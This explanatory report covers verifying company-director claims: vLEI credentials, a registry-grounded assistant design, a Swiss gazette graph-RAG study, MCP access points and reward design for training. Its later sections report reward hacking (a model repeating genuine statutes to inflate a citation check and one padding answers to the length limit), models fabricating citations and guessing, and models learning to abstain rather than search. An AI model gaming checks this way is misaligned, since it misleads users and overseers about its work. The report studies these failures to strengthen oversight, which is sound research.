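| "Someone with Keller's private key signed this letter." | Yes, and nobody has altered the letter since. |
| "A qualified issuer accepted that Keller was a director." | Yes, when it issued the credential. |
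| "Keller is a director today." | Only if the company would have revoked the credential otherwise. |
| "Keller has been a director since March 2024." | No. The credential gives her role but not the date of her appointment. |
| "Everything in the letter is true." | No. A director can sign a false statement. |

A signature shows that the signer's credential was valid at the moment of signing, but the position may have ended a week earlier. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* therefore goes too far in describing each signature as evidence that the signer held a verified position "at that exact moment". The signature also can't show that Keller herself typed the letter, since someone could have stolen her key.

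The credential also does not prove that the appointment was lawful. A court could later find that the shareholders' vote was invalid, even if the issuer followed every rule. GLEIF adds that a valid credential does not guarantee that a company is honest, obeys the law or is safe to do business with.

A valid role credential is authentic in the sense used above. It is not the authoritative record of a British appointment, because Parliament gave the registrar the job of keeping that record. Whether the credential is true depends on the documents, the people who checked them and what has happened since.

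### Adoption and objections

The published examples of the verifiable LEI are mostly trials. In 2026, GLEIF and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested it in a prototype that linked financial networks in Britain, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, Hong Kong and India. A GLEIF competition drew more than 110 submissions, including a tool that lets customers check whether a chatbot really belongs to a company. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, by GLEIF's chief executive (Kech, 2026), presents that tool as a prototype and does not give the number of credentials in use.

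The most immediate objection is that a company needs both an LEI and a contract with an issuer before its directors can have credentials, and many small companies have neither. An assistant that finds no credential for Maria Keller still doesn't know whether she is a director. Kech replies that the foundation exists because regulators in more than 100 jurisdictions already use the LEI. That is a good answer for banks and large traders, but it doesn't help with a local building firm.

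Cost is harder to judge without prices. The process takes two live sessions and at least two people at the issuer, and the company has to keep its LEI active. GLEIF argues that a reusable credential spares companies from proving the same facts every time they open an account. That benefit is plausible for a business that opens accounts in several countries, but a firm with one bank and three customers would have little reason to pay.

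A more fundamental objection is that the issuer's preferred evidence comes from the same registers. If a fraudster has put a false appointment on the British register, the issuer may find it there and treat it as proof. But Keller also has to show her identity document, attend a live session and accept the credential with her own key. These checks would probably stop someone who used her name without her knowledge, but they would not stop a fraud in which she agreed to act as a front or helped a company invent an appointment.

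British identity verification now offers some of the same protection for free, and it covers far more companies. An assistant checking only whether Keller is a director of Alder Bridge would gain little from a credential if the register already showed a recent, verified entry. The credential is more useful when someone sends a contract or a payment instruction in Keller's name, because the register can show that she is a director but not that the message came from her.

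## Building an assistant that answers from registry records

An assistant can run most of these checks itself before it answers. A sensible design uses the language model for the parts that need judgement, such as understanding the question, and ordinary code for identifiers, dates and comparisons.

### The Keller question, step by step

Suppose a user asks on 12 May 2026, "Has Maria Keller been a director of Alder Bridge Ltd since March 2024?" Everything in this example is invented. An assistant with access to the British and Irish registers could proceed as follows:

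1. The model splits the question into a person, a relation ("director of"), a company, and a period that runs from March 2024 to today. This prevents the assistant from answering an easier question, such as whether Keller is a director now.
2. Software searches both registers for the company's name. The company number comes from the search results, so the model has no reason to fabricate one.
3. The search finds a British civil engineering company and an Irish property company, and the assistant asks which one the user means. This prevents conflation, since both companies have a director called Maria Keller. The user chooses the British one.
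4. Software uses the company number to fetch the current list of directors. This prevents the assistant from relying on an old copy or on the wrong row of the search results.
5. The model drafts the answer but writes a short label, called a *handle*, wherever a value from the register belongs. Code replaces each handle with the value, which prevents copying errors.
6. Code checks that every handle in the draft belongs to a record from step 4, that the draft contains no other identifiers or dates, and that its "yes" or "no" agrees with the dates in the record. A second model can check the remaining wording. This prevents claims that the record doesn't support.
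7. The assistant shows the answer with the company number, the date of the lookup and a link to the register entry. This prevents a mix-up or an outdated answer from going unnoticed.
8. If a step fails, the assistant reports the failure and leaves the question unanswered. This prevents it from falling back on parametric memory.

In step 5, the software might label the company C1 and Keller's entry D1. The model could then write, "Yes. The register lists {D1.name} as a director of {C1.name}, appointed on {D1.appointed}, with no resignation date." The user would read, "Yes. The register lists Maria Keller as a director of Alder Bridge Ltd, appointed on 4 March 2024, with no resignation date."

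The handles protect only the two names and the appointment date. The model wrote "director" and "no resignation date" itself. If the entry listed Keller as the company secretary, the same draft would produce a false answer with correct names and a correct date, and step 6 would have to catch it. A developer can make that check easier by using a handle for the role too, or by writing fixed sentences for common questions. Fixed sentences are very reliable, but they only cover questions the developer anticipated.

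If a search returns two candidates, the assistant could fetch both records instead of asking the user to choose, and report that one Maria Keller joined the British company's board in March 2024 and the other joined the Irish company's in May 2019. With fifty candidates, asking the user is more practical. Even a single search result may be the wrong company, because the user may mean one in a country the assistant didn't search.

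The wording in step 8 should depend on what failed.

| What happened | What the assistant can answer |
|---|---|
| The search finished and found nothing | "I found no company called Alder Bridge Ltd in the British or Irish register today." |
| The register did not respond | "I could not reach the British register, so I have not checked this." |
| The user doesn't know which company it is | Both companies' details, without a choice between them |
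| The draft failed the check in step 6 | The register entry itself, without a summary |

The last reply is less convenient than a sentence, but it gives the user everything the assistant found. The software also has to stop the model from adding an answer from memory after a failed search. ChatGPT sometimes added such answers in Vals AI's legal test.

### Three ways to stop fabricated identifiers

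Handles are one of three main ways to keep fabricated identifiers out of an answer. A developer can also check identifiers after the model writes them, or restrict the model to a list of valid ones while it writes.

| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checking afterwards | Every identifier in the answer exists, provided that code removes those that fail | An identifier may belong to another company |
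| Handles of retrieved records | Every identifier comes from a record that the assistant retrieved | The model may pick the wrong record or misdescribe the right one |
| Generation from a list | Every identifier is on the list | The model may pick the wrong one, and it may pick one even when none is right |

#### Checking afterwards

Checking identifiers afterwards works with any model, including one the developer can't modify. But it has the weaknesses of any existence test, and letting the model replace identifiers that fail the check adds the risk seen in Rao and colleagues' link-correction tests.

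A stricter check compares the answer with the retrieved records instead of the whole registry. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes such a check for statistics. Software first turns the retrieved data into a list of claims, each with its own label and details of what was measured, the place and time, the value, and the unit. The model writes each number together with the label of the claim it comes from. The program that displays the answer then compares the number with that claim and marks it as verified only if they match. Any number without a valid label stays unverified.

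The World Bank's figure for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 is 5.7%. If the model writes "6%" and links it to that figure, an exact comparison rejects the number, but a rule that allows rounding to whole numbers accepts it. Solatorio suggests the data's publisher could set the rule, requiring an exact match for drug doses and a match to one decimal place for economic growth. Appointment dates and company numbers would need to match exactly.

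The display program decides which numbers get the mark, so a model can't add it by writing a tick or the word "verified". Solatorio proves this and several related guarantees, which follow almost directly from how the program works. The guarantees don't cover how often a model attaches the right label, and numbers it leaves unlabelled stay unverified even if they are correct.

The comparison also ignores the words around the number. If the model wrote that Malaysia's economy grew by 5.7% and attached the claim about the Philippines, the number would still pass. Keller's appointment date would also pass in a sentence about another director, so a registry assistant has to compare the name and role as well as the date.

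#### Citing by handle

In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the blogger aarontay describes how handles work for scholarly references. The database gives each passage a unique label, and the model cites only the label. An ordinary program checks that the label belongs to a retrieved passage and replaces it with the stored reference. The model never writes an author, title or year, so it can't invent one.

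An early experiment suggests that models can use handles accurately. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 statistics from basketball games and asked for written summaries. The models wrote the name of a data field, such as the visiting team's city, and a program inserted the value. Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 games and found that GPT-3.5 had chosen the right field 99.77% of the time and GPT-4 99.52%.

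Adding the references after the text was finished worked much worse. A simple program that searched each summary for values from the data got only 35.4% of the references right for GPT-3.5 and 46.1% for GPT-4. Several players may have the same number of points, so finding a "12" in the text doesn't show which player it refers to. A register poses the same problem if three directors joined on the same day.

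People checked the summaries with references about 20% faster. When a model named a field that did not exist, the program printed "undefined", which is easier to notice than a wrong number. In the worst test, this happened in 4% of the summaries.

Handles made little difference when the records contradicted what the model had learned in training. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write obituaries of 167 famous scientists and of invented variants with altered details. They then had a model answer questions from the obituaries and compared its answers with the data. With no examples to follow, 71.8% of answers matched when the obituaries used handles and 69.1% when they did not. With two examples, 78.6% matched with handles and 79.3% without. This may be partly because handles don't help with facts that the model leaves out or writes in its own words.

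Handles also depend on the accuracy of what the assistant retrieves. aarontay describes a nonexistent paper that had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar. The free version of ChatGPT claimed that the paper was real and pointed to a web page that cited it. A handle for that page would have been valid. An assistant could also retrieve a business directory that gives the wrong company number for Alder Bridge and copy it exactly. Handles for company numbers should therefore refer only to registry records.

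A link can lead to the right place and still connect a fact to the wrong text. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) connected 1.7 billion statements from the public database Wikidata to passages in Wikipedia. In a test of a million links, 99.63% led to exactly the stored position. But people who checked 4,200 links judged only about 92% correct, after weighting for the whole collection. Links based on an article's own hyperlinks were correct 97% of the time, compared with 81% for links based on weak matches in an article's introduction.

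#### Generating from a list of valid identifiers

*Constrained generation* rules out every next token that would make the result invalid and rescales the probabilities of the others. If $V$ is the set of tokens that are still allowed and $p(x)$ is the model's original probability for token $x$, the new probability is

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{y \in V} p(y)} \quad \text{for } x \in V.$$

GENRE, a system De Cao and colleagues introduced in 2020, used this method to link names in a text to Wikipedia articles. It generated an article's title token by token. A prefix tree, a branching index of all the titles, limited which tokens could come next, so GENRE could not produce a title outside the index.

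Titles suit this method because they carry meaning, which company numbers mostly lack. Suppose a tiny register contains only the numbers 3172, 3178 and 3905, and a model has written 317. For the next digit, it gives 5 a probability of 90%, 2 a probability of 6% and 8 a probability of 4%. No company has the number 3175, so the constraint removes the 5 and rescales the other two probabilities to 60% and 40%. The model will probably produce 3172, which exists, although it originally gave the 2 a probability of only 6%.

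An unconstrained model would probably have written 3175, and a lookup would have exposed the error. With the constraint, any wrong identifier the model writes still exists in the registry, so $d$ equals 1 in the earlier formula for existence tests, and the test can't catch any errors. The list also has to be up to date, because the model can't produce the number of a company that registered after the list was compiled.

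Constrained generation is more useful on a short list of search results. If the search returned two companies with the handles C1 and C2, the model could choose either one or answer "none of these", but could not write C7. Without "none of these", it would have to choose a company even if both were wrong. Solatorio mentions constrained generation as one way to get models to label their numbers more consistently, but notes that constraining the format doesn't make the contents correct.

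### Capozzi and Helbing's Swiss gazette system

Capozzi and Helbing built and tested a system with many of these parts, described in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026). It answers questions using the Swiss Official Gazette of Commerce, which publishes legally binding notices about new companies, changes of management, bankruptcies and liquidations. The notices are in German, French or Italian, and much of their information is free text.

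The researchers collected 7,014,137 records from September 2018 to September 2025. These describe 2,180,645 separate events, because several records can describe the same event. The researchers stored them in a graph of 5.2 million points, or *nodes*, and 4.7 million links. The nodes represent companies, people, events and names. The graph links a person to a company only through an event, so a user can trace any connection between them back to a notice.

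#### Building the graph

The software took most companies and their official numbers from the structured fields of the records. Most people appear only in the text, so the software used GPT-4o mini to extract the people and companies mentioned in 541,345 notices, along with their roles.

The researchers replaced each long identifier with a small integer so that the model would not have to copy it. They asked the model to return its results under those integers, and code restored the originals. This is the same idea as a handle, but the system uses it only to build the graph. When the model answers a question, it receives the records as text and writes any company numbers itself, so it could still miscopy one.

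To connect different spellings of a name, the software normalises it, sorts the words alphabetically and joins them. "Maria Keller" and "KELLER, Maria" both become "kellermaria". The software treats two names as the same only if the results match exactly, so "Maria A. Keller" remains separate.

When a person or company from the text has the same key as one from the structured fields and appears in the same event, the software treats the two as duplicates and keeps the structured one.

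#### Answering a question

A model first sorts the question into one of five types, such as identifying a company or tracing its history. This step, called the router, determines which tools are available. For example, when asked for the ten largest companies in a city, the system offers tools for rankings and counts but not for exploring individual companies, so that the model doesn't try to work through hundreds of records.

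The model then has up to four rounds to search the graph. If a search finds nothing, the software reports the failure and suggests another approach, such as different search terms. Most searches use prepared queries, but there is also a tool for custom queries, which blocks commands that would change the database.

The software also keeps track of what the conversation has established. If a search finds several matching companies or people, the software enters a disambiguation state and instructs the model to list them all in a table and ask the user which one to investigate. It offers a full profile only after the user has chosen one or if there was only one match. If the user has already selected a company on the screen, the software passes that company's identifier to the model and skips the disambiguation state.

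This follows the same principle as step 3 of the Keller example, but it depends on the model following an instruction. Code that withheld the next tool until the user chose would be stricter. Capozzi and Helbing did not test the system without its conversation states, so their results don't show how many mix-ups the forced question prevents.

Users can open a log below each answer to see the searches and the records they returned. The log makes the system easier to check, though the researchers have not tested whether it helps experts find more errors.

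#### Results and what they depend on

The main test used 60 questions that the researchers wrote and checked against the register data and the original notices. They compared the full system with versions that each lacked one part and with three simpler systems that searched the notices as ordinary documents. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, and GPT-5 scored them for correctness from 0 to 1. The researchers also recorded how often something went wrong during the search on a separate set of 300 questions that GPT-5 generated from the graph.

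| Version | Average correctness, 60 questions | Search problems, 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.83 | 7% |
| Without the router | 0.71 | 28% |
| Without further search rounds | 0.55 | 5% |
| Without people and companies from the text | 0.55 | 33% |
| Search by meaning and keywords | 0.26 | – |
| Search by keywords | 0.24 | – |
| Search by meaning | 0.14 | – |

The full system scored 0.83, compared with 0.26 for the best document search. These are average scores, not percentages of correct answers. In 57 of the 60 cases, the full system retrieved information that overlapped with the reference answer, and in 48 of those the final answer was substantially correct. The other nine answers went wrong even though the system had found relevant evidence.

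The document searches were weak comparisons. Keyword search returned nothing for 40 of the 60 questions and for 279 of the 300. The search by meaning used a small model to represent the notices, which kept the work manageable but may have made the search less accurate. The researchers also did not test a plain lookup that finds a company by name and fetches its entries without a graph. The gap therefore shows the benefit of looking up organised records instead of searching loose text, but not that the records have to be in a graph.

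Extra search rounds helped most clearly, raising correctness from 0.55 to 0.83. The router's effect on reliability is less certain. Search problems occurred on 7% of questions in the full system and 28% in the version without the router, but the researchers used different rules to detect them in the full system and the reduced versions, so part of the difference may come from how they were counted. Of the 84 cases with search problems in the version without the router, only 13 led to answers with a relevance score of 0.1 or less. Across all 300 questions, that version scored slightly higher for relevance than the full system, although the difference could be chance.

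Removing the people and companies from the text caused problems in 97 of 100 name-matching questions. Some of those questions asked for internal labels that exist only in the removed part of the graph, so this version had little chance of answering them.

#### Finding people and their roles

To test how well GPT-4o mini had read the notices, the researchers reviewed 120 of them by hand.

| Extracted item | Precision | Recall | F1 |
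|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.989 | 0.956 | 0.972 |
| Companies | 0.933 | 0.651 | 0.767 |
| Roles | 0.723 | 0.611 | 0.662 |
| Person or company together with its role | 0.701 | 0.482 | 0.571 |

The last row matters most for a question like the one about Maria Keller. The model found nearly every person but recovered fewer than half of the person-role pairs, and about three in ten of the pairs it extracted were wrong. The scoring was already lenient, since it counted broadly similar roles such as "associate manager" and "managing partner" as matches. About 91% of the people in the graph come from this extraction, so an answer about someone's role would need to be checked against the notice.

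The model also read only notices about new companies, bankruptcies and liquidations. A director who joins an existing company would normally appear in a notice of change, which the system could find only through a keyword search of the full text. It used that search for only 2% of the 300 questions. The system also cut each notice to 2,000 characters before the model read it, so the model could miss people named near the end of a long one.

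#### Testing the name keys

The researchers first checked whether names with the same key looked alike, and 96.2% did. That result was nearly inevitable because the software had grouped the names by spelling.

Official company numbers provide a much better test. Only 73% of the pairs of company entries with the same name key also had the same official number, and only 42% of the pairs with the same official number had the same name key. Capozzi and Helbing describe the keys as conservative, which is consistent with the many matches the keys missed, but more than a quarter of the pairs the keys matched were wrong. Most of the errors came from a small part of the graph, since only 1.4% of the name nodes contained companies with different numbers.

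For companies, the official number would be a safer key than a name wherever the record includes one. The gazette has no comparable number for people, so the researchers could not measure how many entries for the same person the system fails to connect. They also don't know how often it treats two people with the same name, such as Maria Keller, as one person.

#### Failed answers

In one conversation, the system treated a company in liquidation as a second company connected to the original, although it was the same company with a new legal status. The next answer repeated the mistake and overstated the number of connected companies. In another conversation, a notice listed the addresses of the headquarters and a new branch. The system gave the branch's address, and later answers about the location were also wrong.

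Some low scores were due to the judge's grading. One question asked whether the gazette had published any notice of a company's dissolution or bankruptcy. The reference answer gave a dissolution notice from 17 December 2020, while the system reported that a court had opened bankruptcy proceedings on 10 December. The judge, GPT-5, gave the answer 0 for completeness. The researchers cite this as a case where a technically accurate detail, such as the date of legal effect instead of the publication date, can lower a score.

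Another answer listed the companies connected to a person's name and included a warning that the database could not show whether the records all concerned the same person. GPT-5 scored the answer only 0.40 for relevance. A developer who used such scores to improve an assistant might remove a warning that users need.

GPT-5's scores agreed fairly well with the researchers' own labels on 40 answers (kappa of 0.70, with partial credit for near misses). That is good enough to compare versions that differ widely, but not to treat 0.83 as a precise measure of accuracy. Independent experts did not write the questions or check the answers. The test also covers only one country's gazette and one small model from 2024, and a newer model might make fewer mistakes after retrieval.

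### Official access points for assistants

Any of these designs needs a way to reach the registry. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. An organisation runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools, describes each one and specifies the inputs it needs. The model chooses a tool and writes a tool call, the assistant's software sends the call to the server, and the server returns the result. The same server can work with assistants from different companies.

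According to Manolova's *Transforming Data into Opportunities* (2026), GLEIF offers several MCP servers for its own search assistant and for others such as ChatGPT and Claude. One server can look up an organisation by LEI or name and retrieve its registration details and corporate relationships from the live database. Others search GLEIF's website and documents or provide statistics. Users of GLEIF's own assistant can choose a mode such as "LEI Records", which makes the assistant less likely to search the wrong source. Manolova describes the answers as reliable and well sourced but gives no error rates.

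LEI records don't list directors, so an assistant checking the claim about Maria Keller would still need the British register, which software can access through a free Companies House API.

France's open-data portal, data.gouv.fr, has its own server, which *datagouv-mcp* on data.code.gouv.fr lists as official. The portal's guide, *Intelligence artificielle*, also offers a "skill", a package users can install in their assistant. Documentation on Mintlify lists ten tools, which cover datasets, outside data services and usage statistics.

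An open data portal is separate from a company register. Glama's *data.gouv.fr MCP Server* explains that the portal only lists the Sirene service, an outside source of data on French businesses. An assistant that finds a company in a downloadable dataset is reading a copy, so it needs to give the copy's date. For the current entry, it should query the service that maintains the data.

Luxembourg's portal, data.public.lu, announced an experimental server in March 2026. It also lists a separate project, *Luxembourg MCP*, which gives assistants 21 tools for official data, from legislation to water levels. The tools are read-only, so an assistant can't use them to alter a record. But a server run by an outside developer can introduce errors, even if the data come from the government. A link to the official source lets the user check that the server has passed on the record correctly.

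GovInsider's *Using MCPs to close the trust gap between LLMs and open data* describes a prototype for open-data portals, developed with government agencies in Brazil and Uruguay. The developers found it relatively straightforward to connect an assistant to a portal, but harder to convey what the data meant. Without that context, the model often supplied its own meaning.

An assistant can misread registry records in many ways, such as by taking the LEI status LAPSED to mean that the company has closed. A server can make such mistakes less likely by sending a short definition with the status.

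## Training models to give claims that can be checked

The designs in the previous section add checks around a model without changing the model. But a tool helps only if the model uses it, and gpt-5-nano kept proposing links that its checker had flagged. Developers can also use registry lookups in training, so that a model learns to search first and cite the right record.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model tries several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For the question about the invented Maria Keller, one round could work like this:

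1. The model receives the question and a registry search tool, and writes eight separate answers.
2. A program extracts the company number, the role and the dates from each answer.
3. It looks up the number and compares the other details with the register entry.
4. It converts the result into a number, called the *reward*.
5. The training software adjusts the model's weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely.

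Several of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO for step 5. It gives answer $i$ an *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

Register entries suit this method because a program can compare their fields exactly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that there is no reliable automatic way to check long answers on general topics.

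### Early work with human raters

The first systems of this kind relied on people instead of lookups to judge answers. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web and collect references for its answers. People compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained the model to write the kind they preferred.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) introduced GopherCite, a model that had to back its answers with quotations. Whenever the model began a quotation, the software allowed only text that appeared word for word in a retrieved document. This guaranteed that the quotation was real but not that it supported the answer. Human raters had to judge whether it did, and they also judged whether the answer was plausible.

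### Four answers and three graders

A program can do more of that work when the source is a register. Suppose the register lists Keller as a director of Alder Bridge Ltd since March 2024, and a model gives one of four answers. The table shows the reward each answer gets from three graders. The first checks only whether the company number exists, the second also checks whether the record supports the answer, and the third does both checks and deducts a point for a wrong answer.

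| Answer | Existence only | Existence and support | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", with an invented number | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| "Yes", with the number of an unrelated bakery | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| "Yes", with the correct record | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "I could not confirm this." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The existence-only grader gives the bakery's number the same reward as the correct one. Training could therefore teach the model to skip the search and guess a number that is likely to exist.

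When the grader also checks whether the cited record supports the claim, only the correct record earns a point. But a wrong answer and an admission of failure both score zero, so the model still does better to guess. With a 30% chance of picking the right company, it averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by abstaining.

The penalty reverses this. The same guess is now worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and "I could not confirm this" becomes the better choice. In general, if the penalty is $L$ and the chance of being right is $p$, guessing pays only when

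$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. *TIAR* (2026) notes that the common scheme of +1, 0 and −1 fixes the threshold at 50% for every question. A 50% threshold seems low when the user is about to sign a contract with Keller.

### Gaming an incomplete check

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a clear case in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, using a check much like a registry lookup. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on Chinese court cases. One reward came from a program that compared each cited statute with a database. A citation passed if the statute's name and number were right and the quoted text appeared in the official version. The reward was the share of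 citations that passed, or zero if the model cited none.

| Training | Share that passed | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | Score for applying the right law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.542 | 3.18 | 1.21 | 0.667 |
| With the check always on | 0.934 | 12.46 | 4.87 | 0.669 |
| With the check retired once progress stalled | 0.761 | 4.27 | 1.48 | 0.681 |

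With the check always on, the model learned to cite the same genuine statutes repeatedly, which raised the share of citations that were genuine. The score for applying the right law hardly moved. Some of the improvement was real, since the averages imply that false citations fell from roughly 1.5 to 0.8 per answer. That alone would have raised the share to about 0.68, so repetition accounts for most of the rise to 0.93.

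As a remedy, Hu and colleagues dropped each extra reward when performance on separate test questions stopped improving, and returned to the best earlier version of the model. This raised the average score on their full benchmark from 0.767 before reinforcement learning to 0.779, while keeping all the extra rewards throughout left it at 0.767. Counting each statute once would be a simpler fix for the repetition.

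Some existing rewards already limit the gain from repetition. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to write research reports. Part of its reward is the share of distinct cited labels that match a retrieved passage, so repeating a matching citation doesn't raise that share. A second model then judges whether the passages are relevant and whether they support each claim. The medical model *Baichuan-M3* (2026) is trained with a reward that gives redundant claims less weight.

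A reward that counts citations without looking them up is much worse. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately rewarded Qwen3-8B for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because it stopped giving answers. The reward kept rising with length, so the model wrote until it hit the length limit, which cut off the line where the answer belonged. Every case name they extracted from its output passed a format check, but only a case database could have shown which cases were real.

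### Does ordinary training already reward false citations?

Human raters and model judges often don't look up citations, so ordinary training might accidentally encourage models to fabricate them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested this with 900 questions on law, science and medicine. The main comparison covered twelve open models, including *base* models, trained only to predict text, and versions trained further as assistants.

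Asking for citations raised the share of answers containing a fabricated citation from 34% to 74% in the further-trained models, but lowered it from 9% to 1% in the base models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. The fall in the base models is less informative because they seldom cited anything, and a base model Naboulsi added later fabricated more when asked for citations.

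Naboulsi also trained a simple judge that used only surface features, such as the number of citations, and never checked whether a source existed. The judge chose the further-trained model's answer in 86% of pairs, largely because that answer had more citations.

This is consistent with reward hacking but doesn't prove it. Models trained to follow instructions may supply citations because they were asked to. Most of the rise in fabrication was also already present after the first stage of further training, in which models imitate example answers and receive no reward. Naboulsi acknowledges that establishing the cause would require an experiment that changes the reward.

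The study also shows that some lookups would make a poor reward. Naboulsi's automatic search of five databases agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish fabricated works from real ones missing from the databases. Training on those results would penalize a model for citing obscure but genuine papers.

### Rewarding the path to the record

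A reward can also depend on where the model found its citation. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) describes a three-stage reward. The answer must first have the right format. It then earns up to half a point if the cited law was among the texts supplied to the model, and up to one more point for how well its citations match the correct ones. In a registry assistant, the bakery's number would earn nothing at the second stage unless the search had returned the bakery.

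Two other designs reward the steps between the question and the answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks a question into linked facts and checks that the model has named each person or thing, cited a page that supports each fact, and connected the facts to its answer. For Keller, the chain would run from the company to its number, then to the list of directors. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) addresses models that cite evidence without using it. It alters some of the cited evidence during training and rewards the model for responding to the change.

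Some tasks have no single correct record. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 350 examples to find the paper that a published author had cited, and rewarded only exact matches. The model got no reward for choosing another paper, even one that might support the author's sentence just as well. A question about one company's directors is less ambiguous, because only one company number is right.

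### The argument that scoring rewards guessing

The middle grader in the Keller table gives no credit for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that most AI benchmarks have the same fault. They first made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

Learning to predict text produces errors even if the training text contains none. Facts such as a person's birthday or a small firm's company number follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has not learned. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text.

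The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the errors. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and methods, and most benchmarks count "I don't know" as wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got over three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

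Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, an approach they call an *open rubric*. To test the effect, they added a safeguard to four models. Each model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. The table shows average scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Plain accuracy | With a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
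| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The stated penalty makes the safeguard worth adopting for all four models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all of them.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the argument but finds it stronger for multiple-choice questions, where even a random guess has a fair chance of being right. A guessed company number is almost never right, so guessing one gains the model little. But a wrong guess loses no points, so the scoring doesn't discourage guessing.

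Kalai and colleagues blame fabrication on both missing knowledge and bad incentives, but Naboulsi objects that they did not separate the two by experiment. Naboulsi's own attempt was inconclusive. If incentives were the main cause, further training should have increased fabrication most on questions about obscure but real works, and it did not.

How well models follow a stated rule is also uncertain. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in Kalai and colleagues' test scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) argues that a model can abstain without keeping to the threshold it was given. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely specify a confidence threshold.

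### When a model learns only to abstain

Penalties can also fail in the opposite direction, by teaching a model to abstain instead of searching. Suppose a model has not yet learned to search the register, and six of its eight answers about Keller are wrong and two are "I could not confirm this". Each wrong answer gets a reward of −1 and each abstention gets 0, so the mean is −0.75. GRPO gives the abstentions an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong answers about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. Once it abstains all eight times, every reward is equal and learning stops, even though one search would have found the record.

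*KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and finds that groups made up only of wrong answers and abstentions dominate early training. According to *TruthRL* (2025), groups with at least one correct answer push the model away from abstaining. That suggests teaching the model to search before introducing the penalty. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses such collapses mathematically and presents the results as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Its remedy resembles a method in which the model always answers and states its confidence. The model loses the square of the gap between its confidence and the result, so a wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%.

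This problem can be avoided in practice. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives full credit to any answer without errors, including an abstention. A model that always abstained would earn full credit, but a second term in the training objective keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

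It is better to reward abstention only when it is justified. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) rewards refusals only on questions that the supplied documents can't answer. A program can also check the log of a registry assistant's tool calls to see whether the model searched the register before abstaining.

### What human overseers gain

People who supervise AI systems increasingly have to judge work they could not do themselves. Sahoo and Shenk note that lay readers take case citations, Latin phrases and formal structure as signs of expertise, whether or not the answer is right. If the model gives a company number, a supervisor who knows no company law can open the register entry and see whether Keller's name is there.

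Quick checks make sampling practical. If 5% of an assistant's records are wrong, a supervisor who checks 50 answers at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 40%. Programs can check in every answer whether the cited record exists and its fields match, so people only need to examine what the programs can't.

But a check loses some of its value once developers train on it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the share of genuine statutes rose from 54% to 93%, and a supervisor who watched only that figure would have concluded that the model had become much better at legal work. The supervisor needs at least one measure not used in training, such as having a person check whether the cited law applies. Using another model instead of a person is risky, since model judges have given high marks to answers with no usable citations.

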